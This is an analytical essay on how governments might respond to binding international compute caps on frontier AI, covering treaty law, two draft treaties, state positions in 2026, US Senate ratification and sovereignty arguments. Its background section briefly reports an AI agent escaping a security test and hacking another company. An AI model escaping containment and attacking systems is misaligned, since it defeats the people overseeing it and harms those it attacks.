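# How States Respond to Binding International Limits on Frontier AI Development

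## What a binding international limit on frontier AI is, and the ways a state can respond

A binding international limit on frontier AI would be a rule that international law requires states to follow and to impose on developers in their jurisdiction. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of developing them, so what it covers changes from year to year. No such limit exists, and no international body can order a government to stop or shrink a training run. Predictions of how governments would respond therefore have to rely on theories of why states keep commitments, the record of other treaties, and what governments now say.

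### Training compute and the legal terms

Most proposals are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a compute cap limits the FLOP used to train any one model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that a compute threshold works as a first filter for danger because more compute tends to go with more capability, which can bring more risk. Compute is also practical to monitor because it requires physical chips, which inspectors can count and which come from a concentrated supply chain. The thresholds in the proposals the paper reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. The European Union's AI Act puts models above 10²⁵ FLOP in its "systemic risk" class.

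States set a binding limit through a treaty, a written agreement between states under international law. A state usually joins in two steps. First, its representative signs the treaty, which signals an intention to join and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Then the state ratifies the treaty, usually after its parliament or another domestic authority approves, and becomes a party, bound by the treaty's rules once it is in force. States that do not join are called non-parties.

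A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or ratifying a treaty, to exclude or change how particular clauses apply to it. Some treaties forbid reservations. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, also bars any reservation incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, so a state could hardly join a treaty capping compute while reserving the right to ignore the cap.

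Delegation means that states give an international body the authority to set rules, inspect or decide disputes. Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether parties comply. Verifying a compute cap would involve tools such as registers of data centres, records of chip sales, satellite images and site visits.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out broad duties and leaves the specific ones to later protocols, as the UN's climate convention does. A state could join an AI framework convention but decline the protocol containing the cap, which would make it a non-party with respect to the cap.

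### Pledges, declarations and law in 2026

The question became urgent in 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks without constant supervision) escaped from a security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Anthropic and Meta made similar disclosures (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). In September, Amodei (2026) asked for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

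The commitments made that summer were not legally binding. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. A company can abandon a voluntary pledge like this without putting any state in breach of a treaty. Amodei's request was also milder than a cap. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Governments can make voluntary arrangements too. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) describes a voluntary security review that the US government set up in August for advanced models before their release.

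The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is a declaration signed by 22 leaders, not including those of the United States or China. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. As described, the institution would not give states orders. The declaration itself creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

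A binding rule differs from a nonbinding one because breaking it is a legal wrong against the other parties, who can demand that the violation stop and use whatever remedies the treaty gives them. A rule can be binding even if nobody can make a government obey it. States already have one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not cap frontier development.

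### Two proposed limits

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty. They think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could well end in human extinction, so they propose strict limits. Each party would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP by the state itself or any company in its jurisdiction. The limit for further training of models that predate the agreement would be 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would have to report the run in advance, with all the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above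 the 10²⁴ cap, so it would restrict existing practice from the first day.

Verification in the draft starts with the chips. Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster bigger than 16 H100s into declared facilities open to inspection. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Cheating with a single unregistered cluster of legal size would be slow. Sixteen H100s at full capacity perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years.

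The draft would also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient chips, because better algorithms could make a cap that counts only operations ineffective. Verifying these research restrictions looks much harder. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using ordinary intelligence work, but concede that a small project on commonly available hardware might go undetected.

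Who controls the cap matters as much as its level. A technical body would run the system from day to day, under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. The United States and China would therefore delegate rather little authority, while other states would delegate a great deal. An earlier draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority. The United States or China could be outvoted on that council, so both would give up much more authority under the same cap.

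Scholefield and colleagues propose a looser, conditional treaty. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test models, would choose a compute threshold and revise it over time. The proposal names no figure. Developers of models above the threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and risk management. The institutes or other public bodies would examine the models' inner workings at intervals during development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the states would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

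The two designs would bring governments into conflict with the limit at different times. Under a fixed cap, a state knows that a training run is illegal before anyone buys chips for it. Under the conditional treaty, the conflict comes mid-project, after the company has spent its money, and depends on a judgement that the state can dispute. Another weakness of the conditional treaty is that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so a government's own testers would be ruling on its national champion. That would make the treaty easier to join, but its rules would probably also be easier to bend.

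### Eight responses to one cap

The table below sorts the ways a state might respond. Most can be distinguished by whether the cap binds the state and whether the state breaks it.

| Response | What the state does | Does the cap bind it? | Is it in breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to join | Stays out, or signs and never ratifies | No | No |
| Obstruction | Acts to stop other states from adopting or applying the rule | Only if it is a party | Depends on the means |
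| Joining with exemptions | Ratifies with a reservation or a negotiated carve-out | Yes, outside the exemption | No |
| Compliance | Acts as the rule requires, for whatever reason | Yes | No |
| Secret violation | Breaks the cap and hides it | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to enforce at home | Does not stop a developer in its jurisdiction from breaking the cap | Yes | Yes |
| Open defiance | Refuses to obey, admits it, and remains a party | Yes | Yes |
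| Withdrawal | Formally leaves the agreement | Until the exit takes effect | No, if it follows the terms |

Suppose that Scher and colleagues' draft is in force, and that the leading AI company in Ruritania, an invented country, wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is fifty times the cap. The run would need about 13,000 H100s working at half their rated speed for three months.

If Ruritania never ratifies, it can let the company go ahead without violating the treaty, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. It would have difficulty getting the chips, however, because the draft reserves them for parties. Ruritania might also prefer that no state had a cap, and press a chip-making neighbour not to ratify or offer it a trade deal for staying out. This is obstruction, which differs from refusal because it targets other states' choices. A party can also obstruct, sometimes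 lawfully. For example, if Ruritania joined the treaty and won a seat on the Executive Council, it could veto every proposed inspection.

Ruritania could also join and ask for an exemption. The draft allows the technical body to authorise runs above the cap for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, so the company rewrites its application to describe the model as medical. If the model really is medical and the technical body agrees, Ruritania complies. If it is a general-purpose model described as medical, the exemption doesn't cover the run and Ruritania is in breach.

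A state complies when its conduct stays within the limit, whatever the reason. Ruritania complies if it forbids the run and the company trains something smaller, but it would also comply if the company had simply run out of money. A high rate of compliance can therefore be weak evidence of an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Compliance also does not guarantee effectiveness, because Ruritania could obey the cap while its company's models kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If research continued at that rate, after three years a legal run at the cap could match one that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start.

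Suppose instead that the training happens. In a secret violation, the government knowingly helps. A ministry finds the company an undeclared building, for example, and the 13,000 chips never appear on the register. In a failure to enforce at home, the government has passed the law, but its regulator has only a dozen staff and no right to enter sites, or officials avoid investigating because the company employs so many people in the capital. Both are breaches under the draft, because each party undertakes not to conduct such runs and not to permit them. They differ in what the government knew and wanted, which outsiders will often struggle to establish. The draft helps distinguish them by requiring a party that discovers an illegal run to halt and report it, so a Ruritanian government that finds the run and keeps quiet is committing a secret violation, even if it began as weak enforcement.

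Open defiance requires no investigation to detect. For example, the technical body orders a halt, and Ruritania's president announces on television that the run will continue and that Ruritania remains a loyal party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for catching hidden violations do nothing to prevent overt ones. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If Ruritania uses that time to argue that the run was legal, it is using the procedure as intended, not defying the agreement, provided that the company stops the run during the dispute.

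Last, Ruritania can withdraw. The draft allows this with 12 months' notice if a state decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year, the state must give up its large chip clusters or have them permanently disabled. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could not readily find a condition this strict in past treaties. Lawful withdrawal would therefore leave the company without the machines it wanted to use. If the company starts training right after Ruritania gives notice, the government is openly defying a rule that still binds it for another year.

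## Refusing to join: where governments stand and what ratification requires

A state that dislikes a compute cap can refuse to join, which is easier than breaking the cap or giving a year's notice to withdraw. No government has had to make that choice yet, because nobody has opened a cap for signature. But many leaders took positions on international control of AI in the autumn of 2026, mostly at the United Nations. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Assembly debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

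### The United States

The American position is the clearest and the most hostile. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN*. He said that the United States was far ahead of China, that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in, and that the Justice Department would keep watch. A day later Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that fast progress was no reason to pause development or to build new global structures around it, and that each government should write rules for its own people (News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) has longer quotations).

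This position predates the September debate. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Kratsios also recalled, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), that Vice President Vance had used the previous year's summit to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. The wording hardly changed between the February and September speeches, although the attack on Hugging Face and the lab chiefs' appeal for a slower pace came between them. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he granted that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching (VOA).

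The State Department came closest to a softer line. In June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, opposed global standards but saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues. He said talks with allies about certain national security threats were continuing (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)).

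American officials raise two objections that a treaty drafter would have to treat differently. Kratsios objects mostly to the form, telling the Council that no "global regulator" would secure a prosperous future (quoted by MeriTalk). Scher and colleagues' draft would partly address this by giving Washington a veto on the Executive Council. Trump objects to the substance. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Changing the voting rules would not resolve this objection, because a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would wipe out much of the advantage that comes from training bigger models, and Trump says he means to keep that advantage.

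What Washington offers in place of a treaty is self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
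- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company fixes problems

None of the four layers caps compute. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, although the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball interprets the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

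The accord could help or hinder a future treaty. An administration can cite it as proof that no treaty is necessary, and Kratsios had used the government's testing work with the labs in roughly that way six days earlier. But companies that are used to outside auditors might find a treaty's inspectors easier to accept.

### China and Russia

Chinese diplomats speak much more warmly of international governance, but this does not mean China is ready to accept a cap. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called at the Security Council on 23 September for a global governance framework with broad consensus behind it, with the UN as the main channel and a bigger say for developing countries. He also called for better regulation and emergency response, caution in military uses, and humans keeping the final decision. Xi said at the White House the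 next day that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

Fu was more specific about what other countries should give up than about what China would. He defended each state's right to choose its own AI products and services, and he attacked exclusive circles that force countries to pick a side. He accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to stay ahead (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He returned to the Council on 24 November and warned against technological barriers and an overstretched idea of national security (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). Most of this is probably aimed at American controls on chip exports. He does not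 offer in any of these accounts to cap Chinese developers' compute or to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

Beijing regulates its own companies with rules on algorithms and training data, and it makes them label AI-generated content, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* notes. So it can probably make developers obey a cap if it wants to. But labelling rules are weak evidence about whether it would accept a limit on capability, with foreigners checking compliance. Trump claimed before the September summit that China, like him, wanted to leave AI exactly where it is. Chinese officials' statements neither confirm this nor rule it out.

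The international projects that China sponsors also set few limits. Fu invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he described as an open platform and the first intergovernmental body for AI. Just Security compared China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan with its American counterpart and found the Chinese plan more useful as a sign of where policy is heading than as instructions for Chinese developers.

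Scher and colleagues' two-country council also conflicts with what China says it wants, which is for the UN to lead and poorer countries to have more influence. Beijing might well drop that preference in exchange for a veto, but the countries it has been advocating for would see it do so.

Russia's deputy ambassador took a position closer to the American one. According to 尚 and 谭's Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), he told the September meeting that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would allow any participant, including Russia, to block an agreement.

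### The Call for Control

Most of the governments keenest on a new institution have no frontier developer of their own. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. The original list from the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names but covers 20 states, because two of the signatories are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Press counts have varied partly because the text remains open for endorsement.

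Neither France nor Britain is on the original list, but a missing signature does not seem to be a reliable sign of opposition. Two days later, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states at the Security Council to write common rules within the UN. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, told the council that governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

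The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution, which Støre compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). The comparison overstates what the Call proposes. The nuclear agency's inspectors work under legally binding agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons, while the Call contains no such obligation and no penalty.

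Testing before deployment also comes too late to cap development. A company could train a model of any size, use it internally for a year, and still do what the Call asks as long as it tested the model before release. The Straits Times observed that the leaders do not outright suggest slowing down. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected instead that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while European and American authorities could already act against the companies under existing law (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

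Many of these states have a decent reason to ratify a real cap. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, pointed out that the risks cross borders, so a small country cannot guard against them alone. A limit on the largest training runs would also place little burden on most of the signatories, because they have few or no companies that train above it. The rest of Scher and colleagues' draft would burden them more, because its rules on chip clusters would cover universities and hospitals as well as AI labs.

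These governments also want more AI. In April, Canada and Finland agreed to cooperate on "sovereign" AI, technology under their own control (Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026)). In June the G7 leaders, including those of Canada and Germany, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). A government that hopes for such access has a reason not to join a treaty that Washington opposes. The Call's signatories warn against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, so a cap would probably attract more of them if membership came with access to models.

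### What the United States and China have agreed with each other

The Trump administration rejects global governance but has made some small agreements with Beijing. At the Washington summit in September, the two leaders set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, according to which the next exchange will take place in November at the latest. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement with few details.

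One government could use such a channel to warn the other that an agent had escaped and was attacking systems abroad, but the channel does not oblige either government to prevent the escape.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House published. The Shenzhen agreement covers far more decisions, but neither side has much to hold the other to when the public knows of it only from a television interview. Even a written version would cover only the military use of AI and would not limit the training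 of models.

As of 5 December 2026 the G20 summit in Florida, where Trump and Xi plan to meet next, had not yet taken place.

### Joining with exemptions: the Council of Europe convention

A state can also join a treaty that already exempts the activities it cares about, such as the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI. The Council is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Non-members including the United States, Canada and Japan helped negotiate the convention.

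The convention forbids reservations, apart from a narrow option for federal states. Its exemptions are instead written into Article 3. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. It also excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures", and declares its choice when it joins. During the talks, American officials pushed to leave companies out unless a state opted to include them.

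If drafters copied those clauses into a compute cap, the cap would restrict very little. The Ruritanian company is private, its run is research and development on a system that nobody can use yet, and the government could easily call the run vital to national security. Any one of the clauses might exempt it.

A human-rights treaty with exemptions still does some good in the areas it covers, but a cap on AI training runs with even one exemption may do almost none, because the exempt run could be the dangerous one. Drafters of a cap therefore have reason to allow fewer exemptions than the Council of Europe did, and they would presumably lose some members as a result.

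Even with its generous terms, the Council of Europe's AI convention has been slow to gain parties. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Georgia, Andorra and San Marino signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, but a year after it opened, nobody had ratified it. Four of the signatories, Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Canada, endorsed the Call for Control in 2026.

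### Getting a cap through the US Senate

A US president can sign a treaty without the Senate, but the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify it. If all 100 are present, 34 can block it. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty capping frontier AI development would need support from both parties. The Senate also has no deadline to vote. President Clinton sent it the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, and it has never held a final vote on it.

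The US Senate does sometimes approve arms-control treaties by the required two-thirds majority. In 2010 it approved New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. The Obama administration had by then promised more than $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. Supporters of a compute cap might have to make a similar concession, perhaps by funding military AI below the threshold. They would also face an obstacle that New START did not, because the cap would restrict some of the country's most valuable companies rather than government-owned weapons.

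A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties by using an executive agreement, which also binds the United States internationally. Congress approves some of these agreements by simple majorities in both houses, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. Presidents make others alone, as Obama did to join the Paris climate agreement in 2016.

A president can join an agreement quickly by acting alone, but that would be a poor basis for a cap. The president's signature would not by itself make it illegal for a company to train a large model. Congress would have to pass a law, or the president would have to interpret an existing one broadly. The next president could also reverse the decision. Trump took the United States out of the Paris agreement, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Trump also revoked an order that set a compute threshold. Biden had issued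 it in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, and it required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but did not limit them. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

A change of government can also undo a signature. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under Biden, and 17 months later Kratsios rejected global governance outright in New Delhi. In 2019 Trump formally told the UN that the United States would not ratify the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Obama administration had signed. This ended the US obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

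Most other governments can ratify treaties more easily than the United States can. A British government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and can ratify it if neither house objects, though the House of Commons can block ratification indefinitely by repeating its objection. In China the decision belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which does not defy the party leadership. A Chinese signature should therefore be a better sign of ratification than an American one, but China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has still not ratified it.

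Congress could also limit frontier AI without a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That same month, Representative Yassamin Ansari, also a Democrat, wrote that a pause and a ban could not wait until 2027.

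The bill has not become law, and if Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. If a similar bill passed, a treaty would become much easier to ratify, because American companies would already be subject to a limit and would have a strong reason to want their Chinese competitors subject to one too.

### What the polls measure

American voters are more worried about AI than their government is. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll from October, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

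Neither figure measures support for a treaty. Someone who thinks that AI is moving too fast may still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or may doubt that China would comply. A useful survey would have to state the treaty's terms and preferably include the best arguments against them, since voters would hear those arguments during a ratification fight.

Even clear public support may not be enough to get a treaty ratified. In 1999 polls, large majorities of Americans favoured the nuclear test ban, but the Senate rejected it 51 to 48. Few senators expected to lose their seats over it. Public opinion on AI would have to decide elections, or at least look as if it might, before it could persuade the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty.

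### How far public statements predict conduct

Leaders face almost no consequences for what they say about a treaty before it exists. They can easily endorse limits in general when nobody has proposed a specific numerical limit, and rejecting limits can be a way to get better terms later. With past treaties, both endorsements and rejections have sometimes failed to predict whether a state would join.

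At the UN General Assembly in 1994, President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel landmines. Three years later, he refused to join a treaty banning them after the other negotiators turned down the exceptions he wanted, including one for Korea. Other governments have rejected a treaty and later joined it. China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years as a device of the superpowers, and France declined to sign it in 1968, but both joined in 1992.

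The climate talks of the 1990s suggest that senators' statements are a better guide than diplomats' to whether the United States will ratify a treaty. In July 1997 the Senate resolved, by 95 votes to 0, that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that set new limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year anyway but never sent it to the Senate, so the United States never ratified it.

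These few famous cases are not a representative sample, but they are a reason to discount the Call for Control fairly heavily. Its signatories have endorsed a purpose, as Clinton did in 1994, but have not yet seen the terms. The French and Chinese reversals are only limited reassurance, because they took 24 years and the treaty recognised both countries as nuclear powers, so neither had to give up the weapons it had built in the meantime. A compute cap would restrict its members from the first day. Frontier models also improve so quickly that a three-year refusal could matter as much as a 24-year refusal did for nuclear weapons.

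Anyone who took Kratsios at his word in February 2026 would have correctly predicted what American officials did at the UN in September and what Trump said in Shenzhen, but might well have missed the incident channel with China. On this limited evidence, American statements have so far been a good guide to how Washington treats global bodies and a worse one to what it will arrange privately with Beijing. A two-country agreement therefore has somewhat better prospects than a UN one, though Trump's refusal to slow down applies to both.

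Actions that take money or political effort would be better evidence of where the other governments stand than more speeches. The signatories of the Call could sponsor a UN resolution that opens negotiations, or fund a staff to work out how verification would work. Those that signed the Council of Europe convention could ratify it, which should be easy given how much it exempts. In the United States, a cap probably has to wait for an incident serious enough to change Trump's mind, or for a new president in January 2029. Its supporters would then still need to find the votes in Congress.

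## The sovereignty objection and the replies to it

Governments that reject international limits on AI usually appeal to sovereignty. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, Kratsios's alternative to a global regulator starts with "sovereign nations". But sovereignty has several meanings, and a compute cap would greatly restrict it in some senses and barely affect it in others.

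### Four meanings of the word

Krasner (2001) distinguishes four kinds of sovereignty in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*. Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders, such as goods, money, people and ideas. Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority inside the country and its ability to make people obey. Westphalian sovereignty is freedom from outside authority within the state's territory. (Krasner prefers "Vattelian", after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, because the 1648 Peace of Westphalia had almost nothing to do with the idea.) International legal sovereignty is the standing that states recognise in one another, including the capacity to make treaties.

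A state can have one kind of sovereignty without another, and it can use one kind to give up another. Krasner's example is the European Union, whose members used their legal sovereignty to sign treaties that set up a court with authority over them all.

The table applies the four meanings to Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

| | Westphalian | International legal | Domestic | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
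| Compute cap | Little effect while the number is fixed | Intact if the state joined freely | Government needs more control over its developers | State must track chips that cross its borders |
| Foreign inspectors | Reduced, most of all where they can refuse approval | Intact if the state joined freely | Government may learn more about its own labs | State must let inspectors in |
| Body that can halt training | Reduced, unless the state has a veto | Intact if the state joined freely | Government shares its authority over developers | Little effect |

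The cap is the least intrusive of the three, because it commits a state only to restricting its own companies. The inspectors are more intrusive, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would let either the American or the Chinese inspector refuse a training run or demand changes to it. A Chinese official could therefore block a medium-sized run in Texas. The United States could veto decisions of the technical body, but the draft gives it no obvious way to overrule a Chinese inspector.

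States without a veto would lose much more sovereignty than the United States and China. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring finds worrying capabilities. The United States could veto an order to pause an American training run, but a state without a veto would have to either obey the order or defy it. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. A state without a veto would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

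Governments have often accepted losses of this kind. Krasner argues in *Sovereignty* that political leaders have usually respected legal sovereignty but treated Westphalian sovereignty as provisional, because they care more about staying in power than about abstract principles. If so, some of the governments that now invoke sovereignty against a cap would probably drop the objection in exchange for a good enough deal. But this only concerns their motives, and their arguments still need answers.

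### Self-government

Kratsios told the Council that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Only representatives whom the people can vote out should make the rules that the people live under.
2. American voters cannot vote out the officials of an international body.
3. So an international body should not make rules for American AI developers.

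The sovereignty objection is not specific to AI and would count equally against the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit American chemical plants.

The usual reply is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to a treaty. The classic authority for this is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). In March 1921, Germany refused to let the Wimbledon, a British steamship carrying munitions to the Polish naval base at Danzig, pass through the Kiel Canal, because it had issued neutrality orders during the war between Poland and Russia. The Treaty of Versailles, however, required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany argued that its rights as a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not give up in advance.

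The judges rejected Germany's argument and ordered it to pay compensation. They held that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". A government that claimed it could never sign away its power to regulate AI would be making much the same argument, and would presumably lose too.

Wimbledon is an awkward case for an argument from consent, though, because Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of renewed war. Krasner holds that legal sovereignty is compatible with any agreement that the state was not coerced into. The United States and China could easily meet that condition. Smaller states might feel they had little choice, since the draft keeps chips from non-parties and its drafters envisage sanctions against holdouts. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty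 is void if it was procured by an unlawful threat or use of force, but economic pressure does not make it void. A small state that joined to get chips would therefore have legally consented.

The draft agreement would let parties sabotage or even bomb AI hardware in any country, including one that has not joined, as a last resort against the development of superintelligence. Consent cannot justify an attack on a country that never agreed to the limits. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence instead, which is a much more contested basis when the attack comes before any harm.

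The Wimbledon judges added that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, but not in a way that contradicts its plain words. In a 2009 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over a river, the International Court of Justice declined to read such clauses narrowly by default. Under either approach, a drafter who wants a cap to hold up in a dispute should prefer a number like 10²⁴ FLOP to a phrase like "dangerous AI activities".

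Consent also doesn't fully answer the democratic worry, because senators would approve a text once and a technical body would then make decisions under it for years. A right to withdraw helps because it lets voters take that authority back. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats preserving sovereignty as a design goal and ranks it above ease of verification. He expects states to want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. He also thinks they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. But an easy exit makes the cap less reliable for the other states.

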